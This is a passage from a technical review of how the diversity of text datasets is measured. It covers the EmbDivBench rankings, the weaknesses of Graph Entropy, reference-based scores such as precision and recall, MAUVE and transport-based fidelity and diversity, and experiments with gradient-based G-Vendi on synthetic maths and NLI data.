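The disparity test assumes that topics from different domains differ more than topics from the same domain. Fifty topics from ten domains should therefore be less diverse than fifty topics from fifty domains.

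One version of the benchmark uses simulated 384-dimensional vectors. The program places the domain centres far apart, scatters topic centres around them, and scatters samples around each topic centre, which gives full control over the three components. The other version uses sentences from English Wikipedia, embedded with MiniLM-L6-v2. To get well-separated categories, the researchers repeatedly picked the domain whose name had the embedding farthest from those already chosen, then picked topics within each domain the same way.

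Each sequence has five versions, built with different random seeds. A measure's result is the Spearman correlation between its scores and the correct order of the five datasets, averaged over the seeds. Swapping two neighbouring datasets in an otherwise correct order lowers the correlation for one seed from 1 to 0.9.

On the simulated vectors, six measures had an average correlation of at least 0.9 on every component, with little variation between seeds: the Vendi Score, RKE, DCScore, Graph Entropy, mean pairwise distance and the log-determinant. The first four also did so in all four other dimensionalities tested, from 256 to 4,096.

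No measure met this standard on text. The table shows the best measure in each family, with the correlation averaged over the three components.

| Family | Best measure | Average correlation on text |
|---|---|---|
| Graph-based | Graph Entropy | 0.88 |
| Geometry-based | Cluster inertia | 0.85 |
| Distance-based | Chamfer distance | 0.82 |
| Distribution-based | Vendi Score | 0.77 |

Some measures did much worse on text than on simulated vectors. The log-determinant ordered the simulated disparity datasets perfectly, but its correlation on the text ones was only 0.24. The average correlation of mean pairwise distance fell by about half. The Vendi Score, RKE and Graph Entropy all did better than mean pairwise distance on all three components, both on simulated vectors and on text. On average, the measures did worst on disparity.

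Su and colleagues found no measure that isolates a single component. They looked for a correlation of at least 0.9 with one component and between −0.2 and 0.2 with the other two. If a score rises after someone adds data, it is therefore impossible to tell from the score alone whether the new data brought more topics, a more even spread or more distant topics.

### Graph Entropy

Since Graph Entropy had the highest average on text, it is worth seeing what it computes. For each text *i*, one divides its distance to every other text by the sum of these distances, so that the results add up to 1:

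*f*ᵢⱼ = *d*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *d*ᵢₖ

One then computes the entropy of these shares for each text and adds up the entropies:

Graph Entropy = −Σᵢ Σⱼ *f*ᵢⱼ · ln *f*ᵢⱼ

In set A, each text is at distance 0 from its copy and at distance 3 from the other two texts. Each text's shares are therefore 0, ½ and ½, which give an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. The four entropies add up to a score of 2.77. Set B scores higher, at 4.10, because its distances are more evenly spread.

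Graph Entropy is highest when every text is equally far from all the others, however large or small that distance is. Multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the shares unchanged, so the measure violates monotonicity. Suppose one dataset has four paraphrases, each 0.05 from the others, and another has two cake recipes and two tenancy agreements, with a distance of 0.2 within each kind and 0.9 between the kinds. The paraphrases get the highest possible score for four texts, so the second dataset cannot score higher even though its texts are further apart.

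| Measure | Four paraphrases | Two recipes, two agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Graph Entropy | 4.39 | 3.80 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| Spanning tree length | 0.15 | 1.30 |
| Vendi Score | 1.22 | 2.75 |

Graph Entropy gives the paraphrases the highest possible score for four texts. The other three measures, including mean pairwise distance, rank the datasets correctly. EmbDivBench doesn't test for this error, because none of its sequences shrinks all the distances between texts together. A generator that keeps producing variations of a single question could shrink them in this way.

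Outliers also affect Graph Entropy differently from most distance scores. Replacing the last text in set B with a garbled text at position 20 lowers Graph Entropy from 4.10 to 2.62 but raises mean pairwise distance fivefold. A rare but valuable text at the same position would lower Graph Entropy just as much.

### Which measure to choose

Su and colleagues advise against mean pairwise distance. They recommend Chamfer distance or minimum spanning tree length for measuring variety, Graph Entropy for balance, and minimum spanning tree length for disparity. If no single component of diversity matters most, they recommend Graph Entropy first and the Vendi Score second.

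The ranking of measures on disparity depends heavily on the embedding model. With MiniLM, Graph Entropy had a correlation of 0.80 on disparity and the spanning tree 0.68. When the researchers embedded the same sentences with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, Graph Entropy fell to 0.50. Averaged over these two models and a third, E5, the correlation was 0.70 for the spanning tree and 0.61 for Graph Entropy. Even 0.70 is weak, and Su's group describes its recommendation for disparity as the best available option, not a reliable one.

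The evidence against mean pairwise distance also depends on the embedding model. It did poorly on both variety and balance with MiniLM, but acceptably on both with Qwen3. With E5, it ordered the balance datasets well but not the variety ones. With a model trained to represent style, the measures did not capture the differences in topic at all.

For synthetic data, the Vendi Score is probably the safer of the two general recommendations. It was one of three measures that ordered the simulated datasets perfectly in every dimensionality tested. On text, it ranked second of the three, behind Graph Entropy, when results were averaged over the three meaning embeddings. With MiniLM, cluster inertia and Chamfer distance also beat it. Unlike Graph Entropy, the Vendi Score gives four varied texts a higher score than four paraphrases. With cosine similarity, it took about 3% as long to compute as mean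 pairwise distance, while Graph Entropy took 13% longer than mean pairwise distance. The benchmark's results for balance are still a reason to report Graph Entropy as well.

Several features of the text datasets limit how far these rankings apply. One researcher checked 750 sentences and found that 17.9% did not match their assigned topic. For example, the category "Prisons" contained a sentence about where the inventor of a metal detector had studied. The group argues that these mismatches affect all five levels about equally and should not change their order. The share of mismatches showed no significant trend across levels, but a check of 50 sentences per level could easily have missed one. In the variety sequence, the share ranged from 12% for 10 topics to 28% for 30 topics.

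Even correct labels are only a proxy for meaning. Wikipedia places the closely related topics "History of mathematics" and "Mathematician" in different domains, so some datasets counted as high in disparity may actually be lower. This could partly explain why the measures did worst on disparity.

All the samples are single sentences of 100 to 300 characters from English Wikipedia. The results may not carry over to documents, conversations or instructions with answers, and they provide little evidence about the repeated templates common in synthetic data. Su and colleagues also used one fixed setting for most measures, such as 200 clusters for cluster inertia, so a different setting could change the ranking.

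The benchmark checks only the order of the scores, not the size of the differences. Suppose 10,000 texts are spread evenly over several topics, and two texts are 0.5 apart if they share a topic and 1 apart if they don't. Going from 10 topics to 50 would raise Graph Entropy by only about 0.1%, from 9.195 to 9.207 per text. The rank correlation would still be perfect, but someone comparing two real datasets could easily mistake such a difference for noise. Graph Entropy also grows with the number of texts, so even a slightly larger dataset could score higher without being more diverse.

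## Coverage of and fidelity to a reference dataset

Intrinsic measures cannot distinguish useful from useless variation. Garbled text raises most of them. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* that a model that writes random words gets a perfect Self-BLEU score. A quality filter could remove the random words but would keep well-written but irrelevant text, such as tenancy agreements in a set of recipes.

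People choose a reference dataset to represent the texts they care about, so it shows which variation they want. *Fidelity* is how closely a dataset's samples resemble those in the reference, and *coverage* is how much of the reference's range they span. If the reference is a collection of recipes, random words have low fidelity however varied they are, while a hundred copies of one good recipe have high fidelity but low coverage.

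In the examples below, each text is again a point on a line, and the reference has four texts, at 0, 1, 2 and 3.

### Facility location and partition entropy

*Facility location* takes its name from the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer is near one. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, use it to select a small training set from a large pool, which serves as the reference. For each reference text *v*, one finds the most similar sample *a*, and then adds up these similarities:

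FL = Σᵥ maxₐ *s*(*a*, *v*)

*Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (Yang, Nan and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same idea using distances. It adds up the distance from each reference text to its nearest sample, so a lower total means better coverage. Four samples at 0 give a total of 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and the samples {0, 0, 3, 3} give 2.

Bukharin et al. build their training set one sample at a time, always adding the sample that raises the score most. A near-copy of a chosen sample raises it very little, so the algorithm moves on to parts of the pool it has not covered. To check that the result matched an ordinary idea of diversity, they selected 3,000 of Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and extracted the main verb and first noun of each. Their selection contained more verb–noun pairs than a random one and spread more evenly over them. Choosing the instructions with the highest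 quality ratings reduced the variety of pairs.

Facility location measures only coverage. Replacing one of the four samples at 0 with a garbled text at 20 leaves the total at 6, because the garbled text is not the nearest sample to any reference text. Adding a sample never worsens the score. This matters little when every sample comes from the reference pool, but it makes the measure unsuitable on its own for judging synthetic data. The measure also ignores balance, since {0, 1, 2, 3} plus 96 more copies of 0 still covers the reference perfectly.

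*Partition entropy* reflects balance. To compute it, one divides the reference into *K* clusters with k-means, assigns each sample to the nearest cluster, and takes the entropy of the clusters' shares of the samples, using natural logarithms, as for the effective number.

Suppose there is one cluster at each of the four reference texts. Four samples at 0 score 0, {0, 0, 3, 3} scores 0.69, and one sample in each cluster scores 1.39, the maximum. The garbled text at 20 belongs to the cluster at 3, the nearest one, so {0, 0, 0, 20} scores 0.56 and appears more diverse than four copies of a good text.

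Partition entropy is highest when the data is spread evenly over the clusters, whatever the proportions of the reference. If a reference pool is 90% recipes and 10% tenancy agreements, and each kind forms one cluster, a half-and-half mixture scores highest. The measure is therefore reasonable for correcting an imbalance in the pool, but not for reproducing the pool's proportions.

Neither measure accounts for how far apart the samples are. Yang and colleagues found that datasets of widely separated samples scored rather low on both measures, although models trained on them did well.

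### Precision and recall

Le Bronnec and colleagues adapted a pair of measures from image generation that separates fidelity from coverage. *Precision* is the share of samples that fall within the region occupied by the reference. *Recall* is the share of reference texts that fall within the region occupied by the samples. The calculation has four steps:

1. Embed 4,000 texts from each dataset with GPT-2 Large, and reduce the number of dimensions while keeping 90% of the variance.
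2. Draw a ball around each text that reaches to its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the same dataset (the researchers use *k* = 4).
3. Treat all the balls of a dataset together as its region.
4. Count the texts of each dataset that lie in the other's region.

With *k* = 1, the balls around the reference texts 0, 1, 2 and 3 each have a radius of 1, so together they cover the line from −1 to 4. Four samples at 0 lie inside this range, so their precision is 1. The balls around the samples have a radius of 0 and contain only one of the four reference texts, so recall is 0.25.

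The group measured precision and recall for models from 2023, which continued ten-word openings from web pages. The chat versions had higher precision and lower recall than the versions without instruction tuning, and larger models had higher recall. When the models wrote Wikipedia-style biographies, adding more examples to the prompt raised the chat models' recall up to a point.

One model's output can also serve as the reference for another's. On creative writing prompts, Mistral 7B Instruct had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.83 when Llama-2 70B Chat was the reference. Mistral's output fell almost entirely within the range of Llama's but did not cover all of it. With Mistral as the reference, Llama's precision was 0.82 and its recall 0.98. The values nearly swap because one dataset's precision is, by definition, the other's recall.

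The balls make the measures vulnerable to outliers. In {0, 0, 0, 20}, the garbled text's nearest neighbour is 20 away, so its ball reaches from 0 to 40 and contains the whole reference. Recall rises from 0.25 to 1, although the dataset has only one usable text. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh et al., 2020) had already reported this weakness for images, and that precision and recall can fail to show that two identical distributions match.

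They proposed a replacement for each. Their *coverage* score is the share of reference texts whose own ball contains at least one sample. It uses no balls around samples, so {0, 0, 0, 20} scores 0.5, the same as four samples at 0. Their *density* score counts how many reference balls contain each sample and divides by *k*, which limits the influence of any single ball. But outliers in the reference can still distort it. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) examined an image generator with a density of 2.47, although the best possible score is normally about 1. Four atypical reference photographs had balls so large that each contained more than 10,000 of the 50,000 generated images. Limiting the size of the balls reduced the density to 0.00.

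Precision and recall also depend on the number of texts and on *k*. In Le Bronnec's tests, both levelled off at about 3,000 texts, and both approached 1 as *k* increased.

### MAUVE

Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, describe a score that combines both kinds of error: text that the reference would hardly ever contain, and reference text that the dataset lacks. They embed both datasets, cluster them together, and compute the share of each dataset in each cluster. Let *P* be the shares of the reference and *Q* those of the dataset. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one set of shares is from another:

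KL(*P*‖*R*) = Σ *p* · ln(*p*/*r*)

This is infinite if *P* contains a cluster that *R* lacks, so MAUVE compares both *P* and *Q* with a mixture of the two, *R* = λ*P* + (1 − λ)*Q*. Varying λ from 0 to 1 produces a series of pairs of divergences. The score is the area under the curve through the points

(*e*^(−*c*·KL(*P*‖*R*)), *e*^(−*c*·KL(*Q*‖*R*)))

where *c* is a scaling constant. It is 1 if the shares are identical and lower the more they differ. Changing *c* alters the values but not the ranking of datasets, so scores from papers with different constants are not comparable.

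MAUVE treats the dataset and the reference symmetrically, so its score cannot show whether a dataset omits part of the reference or includes material outside it. Le Bronnec and colleagues demonstrated this with news articles. Their reference contained equal numbers of World and Sport articles. One test dataset contained only World articles, and the other contained equal numbers of World, Sport, Business and Science articles. The first lacks Sport articles and half of the second is off-topic, but their MAUVE scores were almost identical.

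If each topic forms one cluster and λ is ½, the two divergences are 0.14 and 0.29 for the narrow dataset, and 0.29 and 0.14 for the off-topic one. The same swap occurs at every other point of the curve. Swapping the axes does not change the area under it, so both datasets score 0.89 with *c* = 1. Precision and recall would ideally be 1 and 0.5 for the narrow dataset, and 0.5 and 1 for the off-topic one.

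The choice of embedding affects MAUVE more than the choice of divergence. Pillutla and colleagues found that all the divergences they tried ranked models in the same order, and that most language-model embeddings gave useful scores. Versions computed from strings instead of learned embeddings missed trends that the researchers expected. Using few clusters groups different kinds of text together, while using many leaves too few texts in each cluster to estimate its share reliably.

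### Fidelity and diversity from transport costs

*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, by Wang, Manole and colleagues, derives two scores from how far each sample moves when one dataset is moved onto another.

First, suppose every sample may move to whichever reference text is nearest. The average cost is

*N* = (1/*n*) · Σᵢ minⱼ *d*(*x*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)

where *x*ᵢ are the *n* samples and *r*ⱼ the reference texts. *N* is small if every sample resembles something in the reference, even if they all resemble the same thing.

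We can also require the samples to reproduce the proportions of the reference. If both datasets have four texts, each sample must then be matched to a different reference text. The smallest average distance between matched texts under this rule is the *Wasserstein distance*, *W*, and finding the matching that achieves it is called *optimal transport*. *W* is never less than *N*, because the rule only removes possible matchings. The difference, *W* − *N*, is the extra distance that results from having samples in the wrong proportions.

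To put both costs on a scale from 0 to 1, the researchers divide them by κ, the average distance between two texts drawn at random from the reference, and take exponentials:

Fidelity = exp(−*N*/κ)

Diversity = exp(−(*W* − *N*)/κ)

The product of the two scores is exp(−*W*/κ), so together they account for the whole distance between the datasets. The paper defines diversity as coverage of the reference in the right proportions, and a dataset more varied than the reference does not score higher for the extra variety.

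When the reference texts are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, κ is 1.25. If all four samples are at 0, *N* is 0 and fidelity is 1. The samples have to move distances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 to match the reference, so *W* is 1.5 and diversity is exp(−1.5/1.25), or 0.30. If the samples are instead at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, each is 0.5 from its nearest reference text, and moving each down by 0.5 matches the whole reference. *N* and *W* are both 0.5, so fidelity is 0.67 and diversity is 1.

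The table compares the measures on four datasets. Facility location is the total distance, so lower is better. Precision and recall use *k* = 1, and partition entropy assigns a sample halfway between two clusters to the lower one.

| Samples | Facility location | Partition entropy | Precision | Recall | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.30 |
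| 0, 0, 3, 3 | 2 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 2 | 1.39 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 20 | 6 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.55 |

The second and third datasets have the same Wasserstein distance from the reference. Only the separate diversity and fidelity scores show that one dataset is missing part of the reference and the other contains text that differs slightly from it. In the last dataset, the garbled text raises diversity from 0.30 to 0.55 because it counts as covering the reference text at 3, but fidelity falls sharply. The diversity score is therefore safe to interpret only when fidelity is high.

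Even then it can mislead. Suppose the reference texts are the four corners of a square and the dataset is one text at the centre, copied many times. The centre is equally far from every corner, so forcing the copies to spread out across the corners does not increase the distance, and diversity is a perfect 1. Fidelity is 0.44, which passes the 0.37 that Wang and colleagues suggest as a loose lower bound for text of high fidelity. A generator that keeps producing one bland, average text could in principle score well this way, but an intrinsic measure that detects copies would reveal the repetition.

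The researchers first tested the diversity and fidelity measures on texts with known topics. They built ten collections, each with ten categories of scientific papers or Wikipedia articles. Half of the texts in each category formed the reference, and the evaluated datasets contained the other half of the texts from one to ten categories. Diversity rose significantly with the number of categories in all ten collections, by 0.013 to 0.025 per category. Fidelity, which should have stayed level, showed a significant trend in only two collections. When the researchers replaced the reference's categories with unrelated ones, fidelity fell by slightly less than 0.01 per replacement.

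### Synthetic maths problems

A second experiment tested whether the diversity score can predict how well a dataset trains a model. It used GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems that includes about 7,400 for training. Wang and colleagues took a small share of these as seeds, then had GPT-4.1 write many variations of each and GPT-5.2 write the solutions. One example in the prompt changes a problem about selling hair clips in April and half as many in May into one about selling packs of gum in September and twice as many in October.

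The seeds made up 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the training problems. All seven datasets were about the same size, ranging from about seven seeds with 999 variations each to about 740 seeds with nine variations each. The reference contained one synthetic variation of every training problem. The researchers rejected the original problems as a reference because those problems differ in style from GPT-4.1's, which would have affected the scores more than the differences in mathematical structure that the researchers wanted to detect.

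They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model from 2024, on each dataset and tested it on GSM8K's test problems.

| Score | Correlation with accuracy | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | +0.973 | below 0.001 |
| Fidelity | −0.670 | 0.099 |

The diversity score therefore tracked accuracy very closely, even though the researchers had to treat each problem and each solution as a separate point because the embeddings formed no clear clusters. A model with three billion parameters also became more accurate as the number of seeds increased, though it did well even with few seeds.

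However, the correlation comes from only seven datasets, which the researchers built to differ in diversity alone. Accuracy rose with the number of seeds, so any score that also rises with the number of seeds would correlate strongly with accuracy. The experiment shows that the score detects this kind of narrowness in advance, but not that it would pick the better of two datasets that also differ in correctness, difficulty or style. The test problems also resembled the training data.

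The result for fidelity is also weak evidence. With seven datasets, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, so −0.670 is compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. The design also kept fidelity nearly constant, so the result cannot show how much fidelity matters when it varies.

The datasets with more seeds also contained more original GSM8K problems, since the researchers added the seeds to the variations. The additional original problems do not seem to explain the gain, because a model trained on the reference dataset, which contained none, did better than one trained on the original training set.

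### Sanity checks that current metrics fail

A more general objection is that these measures are unreliable even in simple cases. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed* that a metric should measure something useful, have few settings, work with the available amount of data, have clear upper and lower limits, ignore irrelevant transformations such as a change of units, and be fast to compute. They tested six pairs of metrics on artificial distributions for which they knew how a metric should behave. The pairs included Naeem's density and coverage, and the version of precision and recall that Le Bronnec's group adapted.

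Fourteen checks tested whether a metric measures what it should. No diversity metric passed more than seven, and no fidelity metric passed more than nine. The table lists some results for the diversity metrics.

| Check | Diversity metrics that passed |
|---|---|
| The dataset moves away from the reference | 6 of 6 |
| The same, with an outlier added | 5 of 6 |
| Nine of ten kinds disappear one at a time | 4 of 6 |
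| Nine of ten kinds become rarer together | 3 of 6 |
| One broad cluster replaces two separate ones | 0 of 6 |
| One dimension differs greatly and many are identical | 0 of 6 |

Recall failed when the nine kinds became rarer together, but passed when they disappeared one at a time. This is probably because a few samples are enough to cover a kind, so recall barely changes as that kind becomes rarer. Someone using recall on text could overlook a serious imbalance.

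The last check fails because, in many dimensions, a large difference in one dimension has little effect on the overall distance between texts. Suppose two datasets have the same normal distribution in 64 dimensions, except that their averages differ by six standard deviations in one dimension. That dimension alone separates the datasets almost perfectly, but the difference raises the typical distance between a text from one and a text from the other by only 13%, from 11.3 to 12.8. A similar problem could arise if synthetic solutions resemble the reference in everything except their final answers.

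All the metrics also depended on dataset size, many of them even at around 10,000 samples. Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current metric can show whether a dataset is good in absolute terms.

The researchers anticipate the objection that artificial distributions are unlike real data, and answer that a metric that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones. Critics may also say that some checks are irrelevant to a particular use. For example, one check tests whether a metric can distinguish whole numbers from continuous ones, which matters for tables but hardly at all for text embeddings. The researchers answer that all the metrics fail so many checks that removing a few would not make any of them adequate. They accept that an imperfect metric can be useful if its users know where it fails.

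Most uses of these measures only rank datasets against one another, and a ranking can still be sound when the values have no absolute meaning, as long as the datasets are the same size and the comparison uses the same reference, embedding model and settings. The tests also did not include text, MAUVE or the transport scores. However, the transport scores rely on distances too, so the problem with a single differing dimension probably affects them as well. Wang and colleagues cite the criticism and say that they do not solve it.

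Another possible reply is to design better metrics. Salvy and colleagues designed a pair that limits how much each sample can contribute and calibrates the result, so that a score of 0.4 means the dataset does as well as a mixture of 40% good samples and 60% noise. On the same fourteen checks, their coverage metric passed seven, no more than the best earlier one, and they dispute one of its failures. Some of its failures on other checks were narrow, with scores of 0.947 and 0.941 on two perfect matches where the benchmark required at least 0.95. They also found that seven of the original results changed when they reran the benchmark, because its random seeds differ between sessions. The new pair still failed the checks on dataset size and on the single differing dimension, and the researchers developed it mainly on images.

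### Narrow references

Narrow data scores best against a narrow reference, because broader data loses fidelity when it includes texts unlike those in the reference. The table shows fidelity and diversity, in that order, for a broad and a narrow dataset when each serves as the reference.

| Dataset | Reference 0, 1, 2, 3 | Reference 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 and 1 | 0.00004 and 0.55 |
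| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.89 and 0.38 | 1 and 1 |

The broad dataset appears both unfaithful and less diverse when scored against the narrow reference. Its fidelity is so low partly because κ is ten times smaller for this reference, so the same distance counts ten times as much. Wang and colleagues observed a milder version of this effect, in which the fidelity of a single maths dataset rose steadily as they scored it against broader references.

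The choice of reference matters most for synthetic data, because developers often generate it when they have only a small set of real examples. Using that set as the reference gives higher scores to synthetic data that stays close to it, and a model trained on that data may do well on similar tests and poorly on others. A very broad reference, such as general web text, gives higher scores to data covering subjects the model does not need, and a shift away from the intended use can itself harm performance. Coverage can also be measured by how many of a model's internal features a dataset activates, rather than by regions of an embedding space.

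A reference can be narrow in ways its makers do not notice. Le Bronnec and colleagues warn that precision and recall may favour models that reproduce the reference's biases, and propose computing both separately for groups such as genders or ethnic minorities. If 2% of the reference texts are in a regional dialect, a dataset with no dialect texts could still have a recall of 0.98. Its recall on the dialect texts alone would be close to 0 if the embedding model separates them from the rest.

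## Diversity in a model's gradients and internal features

Two maths word problems can have different stories but require the same calculation. A general-purpose embedding model may place them far apart, even though a language model trained on one would learn little from the other. Two recent measures are designed to avoid this mismatch by using data from inside a language model. G-Vendi compares how training on each text would change a model, and Feature Activation Coverage records which of a model's internal features the texts activate.

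### The argument for comparing gradients

The argument starts from the claim that a training sample matters because of what a model learns from it, which can differ from what the sample is about. *GradientSpace* (2025) gives some evidence for this. Across 500 pairs of sentences, the similarity of a pair's embeddings poorly predicted how similarly the two sentences would change Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023.

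A loss gradient is a way to approximate what a sample teaches. The *loss* measures how badly a model predicts a text, and its *gradient* is the direction in parameter space that increases the loss fastest. A training step moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction. If a step of size η on sample *z* changes the parameters from θ to θ′, the loss *l* on a test problem *z*′ falls by about

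*l*(*z*′; θ) − *l*(*z*′; θ′) ≈ η · ∇*l*(*z*; θ) · ∇*l*(*z*′; θ)

In a model with only two parameters, a percentages problem might have the gradient (1, 0), a geometry problem (0, 1), and a test problem that needs both skills (0.8, 0.6). With a learning rate of η = 0.1, training on the percentages problem lowers the test loss by 0.08, and training on the geometry problem lowers it by 0.06. Training on a sample with the gradient (−1, 0) would raise the test loss by 0.08.

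The formula is accurate only for one small step. Real training takes many steps, and the gradients change as the model learns.

*Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han et al., 2025) extends the argument from single samples to datasets. The paper proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that when the test problems are unknown, training gradients that point in many directions should help with more of them. The formula alone does not imply this. Suppose the tests are one percentages problem and one geometry problem, with the gradients above. Training on one sample of each kind lowers each loss by 0.1. Training on two percentages samples lowers the percentages loss by 0.2 and leaves the geometry loss unchanged, so the average gain is the same. The mixed pair is better only if the second percentages sample lowers the loss by less than the first. That is plausible, but the formula leaves out such interactions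 between samples.

Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, measured how much these interactions matter. They compared the effect of training on a group of synthetic texts with the average effect of its members when each was used alone. The more the gradients within a group varied, the further apart the two values tended to be (a Spearman correlation of 0.58 to 0.63). They also prove an upper limit on the gap:

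gap ≤ ½ · β · η² · σ²

Here β is the largest curvature of the loss and σ² is the spread of the gradients. Adding up the effects of single samples is therefore least reliable for the most varied datasets. The hypothesis may still hold, but support for it has to come from training experiments.

Varied gradients can also be a bad sign. *TuneAhead* (2026), a method for predicting the results of fine-tuning, treats low similarity between the gradients of consecutive training steps as a sign of noisy or contradictory data, and associates high similarity with better final accuracy. This is compatible with the view that diverse gradients are useful, because each training step usually averages over a batch of samples, and batches can have similar average gradients even when the samples within them differ a lot. But a sample with a wrong solution may also have an unusual gradient, so varied gradients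 are only desirable among samples worth learning from.

### How G-Vendi works

G-Vendi is the Vendi Score with gradients in place of text embeddings. Jung and colleagues compute it in three steps:

1. For each sample, compute the gradient of the loss on the answer given the question, using Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model that they do not train further. Divide the gradient by its length, so that only its direction matters.
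2. Multiply this vector, which has about half a billion entries, by a table of random +1s and −1s to reduce it to 1,024 numbers.
3. Compute the Vendi Score of the shortened vectors.

The small model in the first step is called the *proxy* because it stands in for the model that will train on the data. The random projection in the second step roughly preserves the angles between gradients. When each projected gradient has 1,024 numbers, the typical error in a cosine similarity is about 0.03.

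Suppose two pairs of maths problems have the similarities below. The scores come from the two-text formula in the section on effective numbers.

| Pair | Embedding similarity | Gradient similarity | Vendi Score, embeddings | G-Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same method, different stories | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.91 | 1.22 |
| Same story, different methods | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.22 | 1.91 |

G-Vendi also has the Vendi Score's weaknesses. It cannot exceed 1,024, the number of dimensions after projection. It also treats opposite vectors as identical, which matters more for gradients than for embeddings. If a dataset contains the same question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", the two gradients could point in nearly opposite directions, and G-Vendi would count the samples as near-duplicates.

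Like any Vendi Score, G-Vendi tends to rise with dataset size, as *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) proves. In one of Jung's experiments, 10,000 samples had a G-Vendi of 63, and 50,000 samples from the same collection had 104.

### An experiment with 300 training sets

Jung and colleagues tested the hypothesis on maths and on natural language inference (NLI), in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each task, a larger Qwen model generated 1.5 million samples, using random examples from existing datasets as prompts. The researchers then drew 300 subsets in total, with 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 samples for maths and 10,000 or 50,000 for NLI.

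Random subsets of one pool all have about the same diversity, so the researchers constructed subsets with a wider range. They made some more diverse by sampling evenly across clusters and others less diverse by repeatedly adding samples similar to those already chosen. They also mixed subsets of different kinds. They clustered and compared samples by gradients and by embeddings, so the Vendi Score of the embeddings had a wide range too. They did not construct subsets using measures such as 2-gram entropy, which may have put those measures at a disadvantage.

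They fine-tuned a model on each subset (Llama-3.2-1B for maths, DeBERTa-v3-large for NLI) and tested it on seven out-of-distribution benchmarks for its task. To keep easy benchmarks from dominating the average, they divided each accuracy by the accuracy of a model trained on the full pool. A score of 8% where the full-pool model scores 10% therefore counts the same as 40% where it scores 50%.

The table shows Spearman correlations with this average for datasets of equal size, which in maths was 100,000 samples.

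| Measure | Maths | NLI |
|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.899 | 0.893 |
| Skill-set entropy | 0.812 | – |
| Vendi Score, embeddings | 0.754 | 0.841 |
| Mean pairwise distance, embeddings | 0.751 | 0.806 |
| 2-gram entropy | 0.736 | 0.664 |
| Average perplexity | −0.631 | 0.597 |

Skill-set entropy is the entropy of the reasoning skills a language model identifies in the problems. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, and its correlation with model performance changes sign between the tasks.

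G-Vendi did best on both tasks, although the embedding model was 14 times the size of the proxy. In maths, a trend line through the G-Vendi scores accounted for 82% of the variation in performance, compared with 66% for the Vendi Score of the embeddings. G-Vendi's advantage in NLI was smaller when measured by rank correlation.

The experiment controlled for quality by drawing every sample from the same pipeline, which makes large differences in quality unlikely but doesn't rule them out. A less diverse subset, built around a few similar problems, could also be easier than average or contain more errors. "Out-of-distribution" is also a matter of degree. One of the maths benchmarks, GSM-IC, consists of school problems from GSM8K with irrelevant sentences added, and GSM8K was one of the two datasets that supplied examples for the prompts.

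The choice of proxy affects the result considerably. On the maths subsets with 10,000 samples, the correlation was 0.898 with the original proxy and 0.909 with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but fell to 0.772 with the version of the Qwen proxy without instruction tuning. Using the less suitable version of the same small model could therefore lose much of G-Vendi's advantage.

The ranking of datasets seems to depend less on which model is trained on them. When three different models were trained on five of the maths subsets, the more diverse subsets gave better results for every model. For Llama-3.1-8B, out-of-distribution accuracy differed by up to 25.4% between subsets of the same size. Five subsets are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but the differences are large.

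### Diversity and scale

In the same experiment, models trained on a varied dataset of 10,000 maths samples often did better on the out-of-distribution benchmarks than models trained on a less varied one of 100,000. Size mattered more on the test sets of GSM8K and MATH, which resemble the training data. Diversity still correlated with performance there, but more weakly at every dataset size. Among datasets of 100,000 samples, a G-Vendi score below about 40 clearly harmed in-distribution performance, but raising it above that level did not necessarily help.

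This agrees with the conclusion Havrilla and colleagues drew from earlier work, and adds evidence from a controlled experiment. A plausible reason for the difference is that in-distribution tests reuse the kinds of problems that even a narrow dataset contains, so more training on them continues to improve performance. However, the large datasets that performed worse than small ones were deliberately made narrow. Since G-Vendi normally rises with size, a set of 100,000 samples has to be very repetitive to score below a set of 10,000. The result therefore doesn't suggest that a developer could discard 90% of an ordinary dataset without hurting performance.

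### Varied reasoning and varied personas

To find out what G-Vendi responds to, Jung and colleagues generated two collections of 100,000 maths problems. *DiverseReason* used 10,000 example problems and 100 personas, and *DiversePersona* used 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. *DiverseReason* therefore has more varied reasoning, while *DiversePersona* has more varied topics and phrasing. The table shows results for samples of each collection, with performance as a percentage of the reference model's.

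| Dataset | Samples | Out-of-distribution performance | G-Vendi | Vendi Score, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiverseReason | 10,000 | 54.8 | 63.2 | 22.0 |
| DiversePersona | 10,000 | 38.2 | 51.9 | 24.5 |
| DiverseReason | 50,000 | 63.5 | 103.6 | 30.8 |
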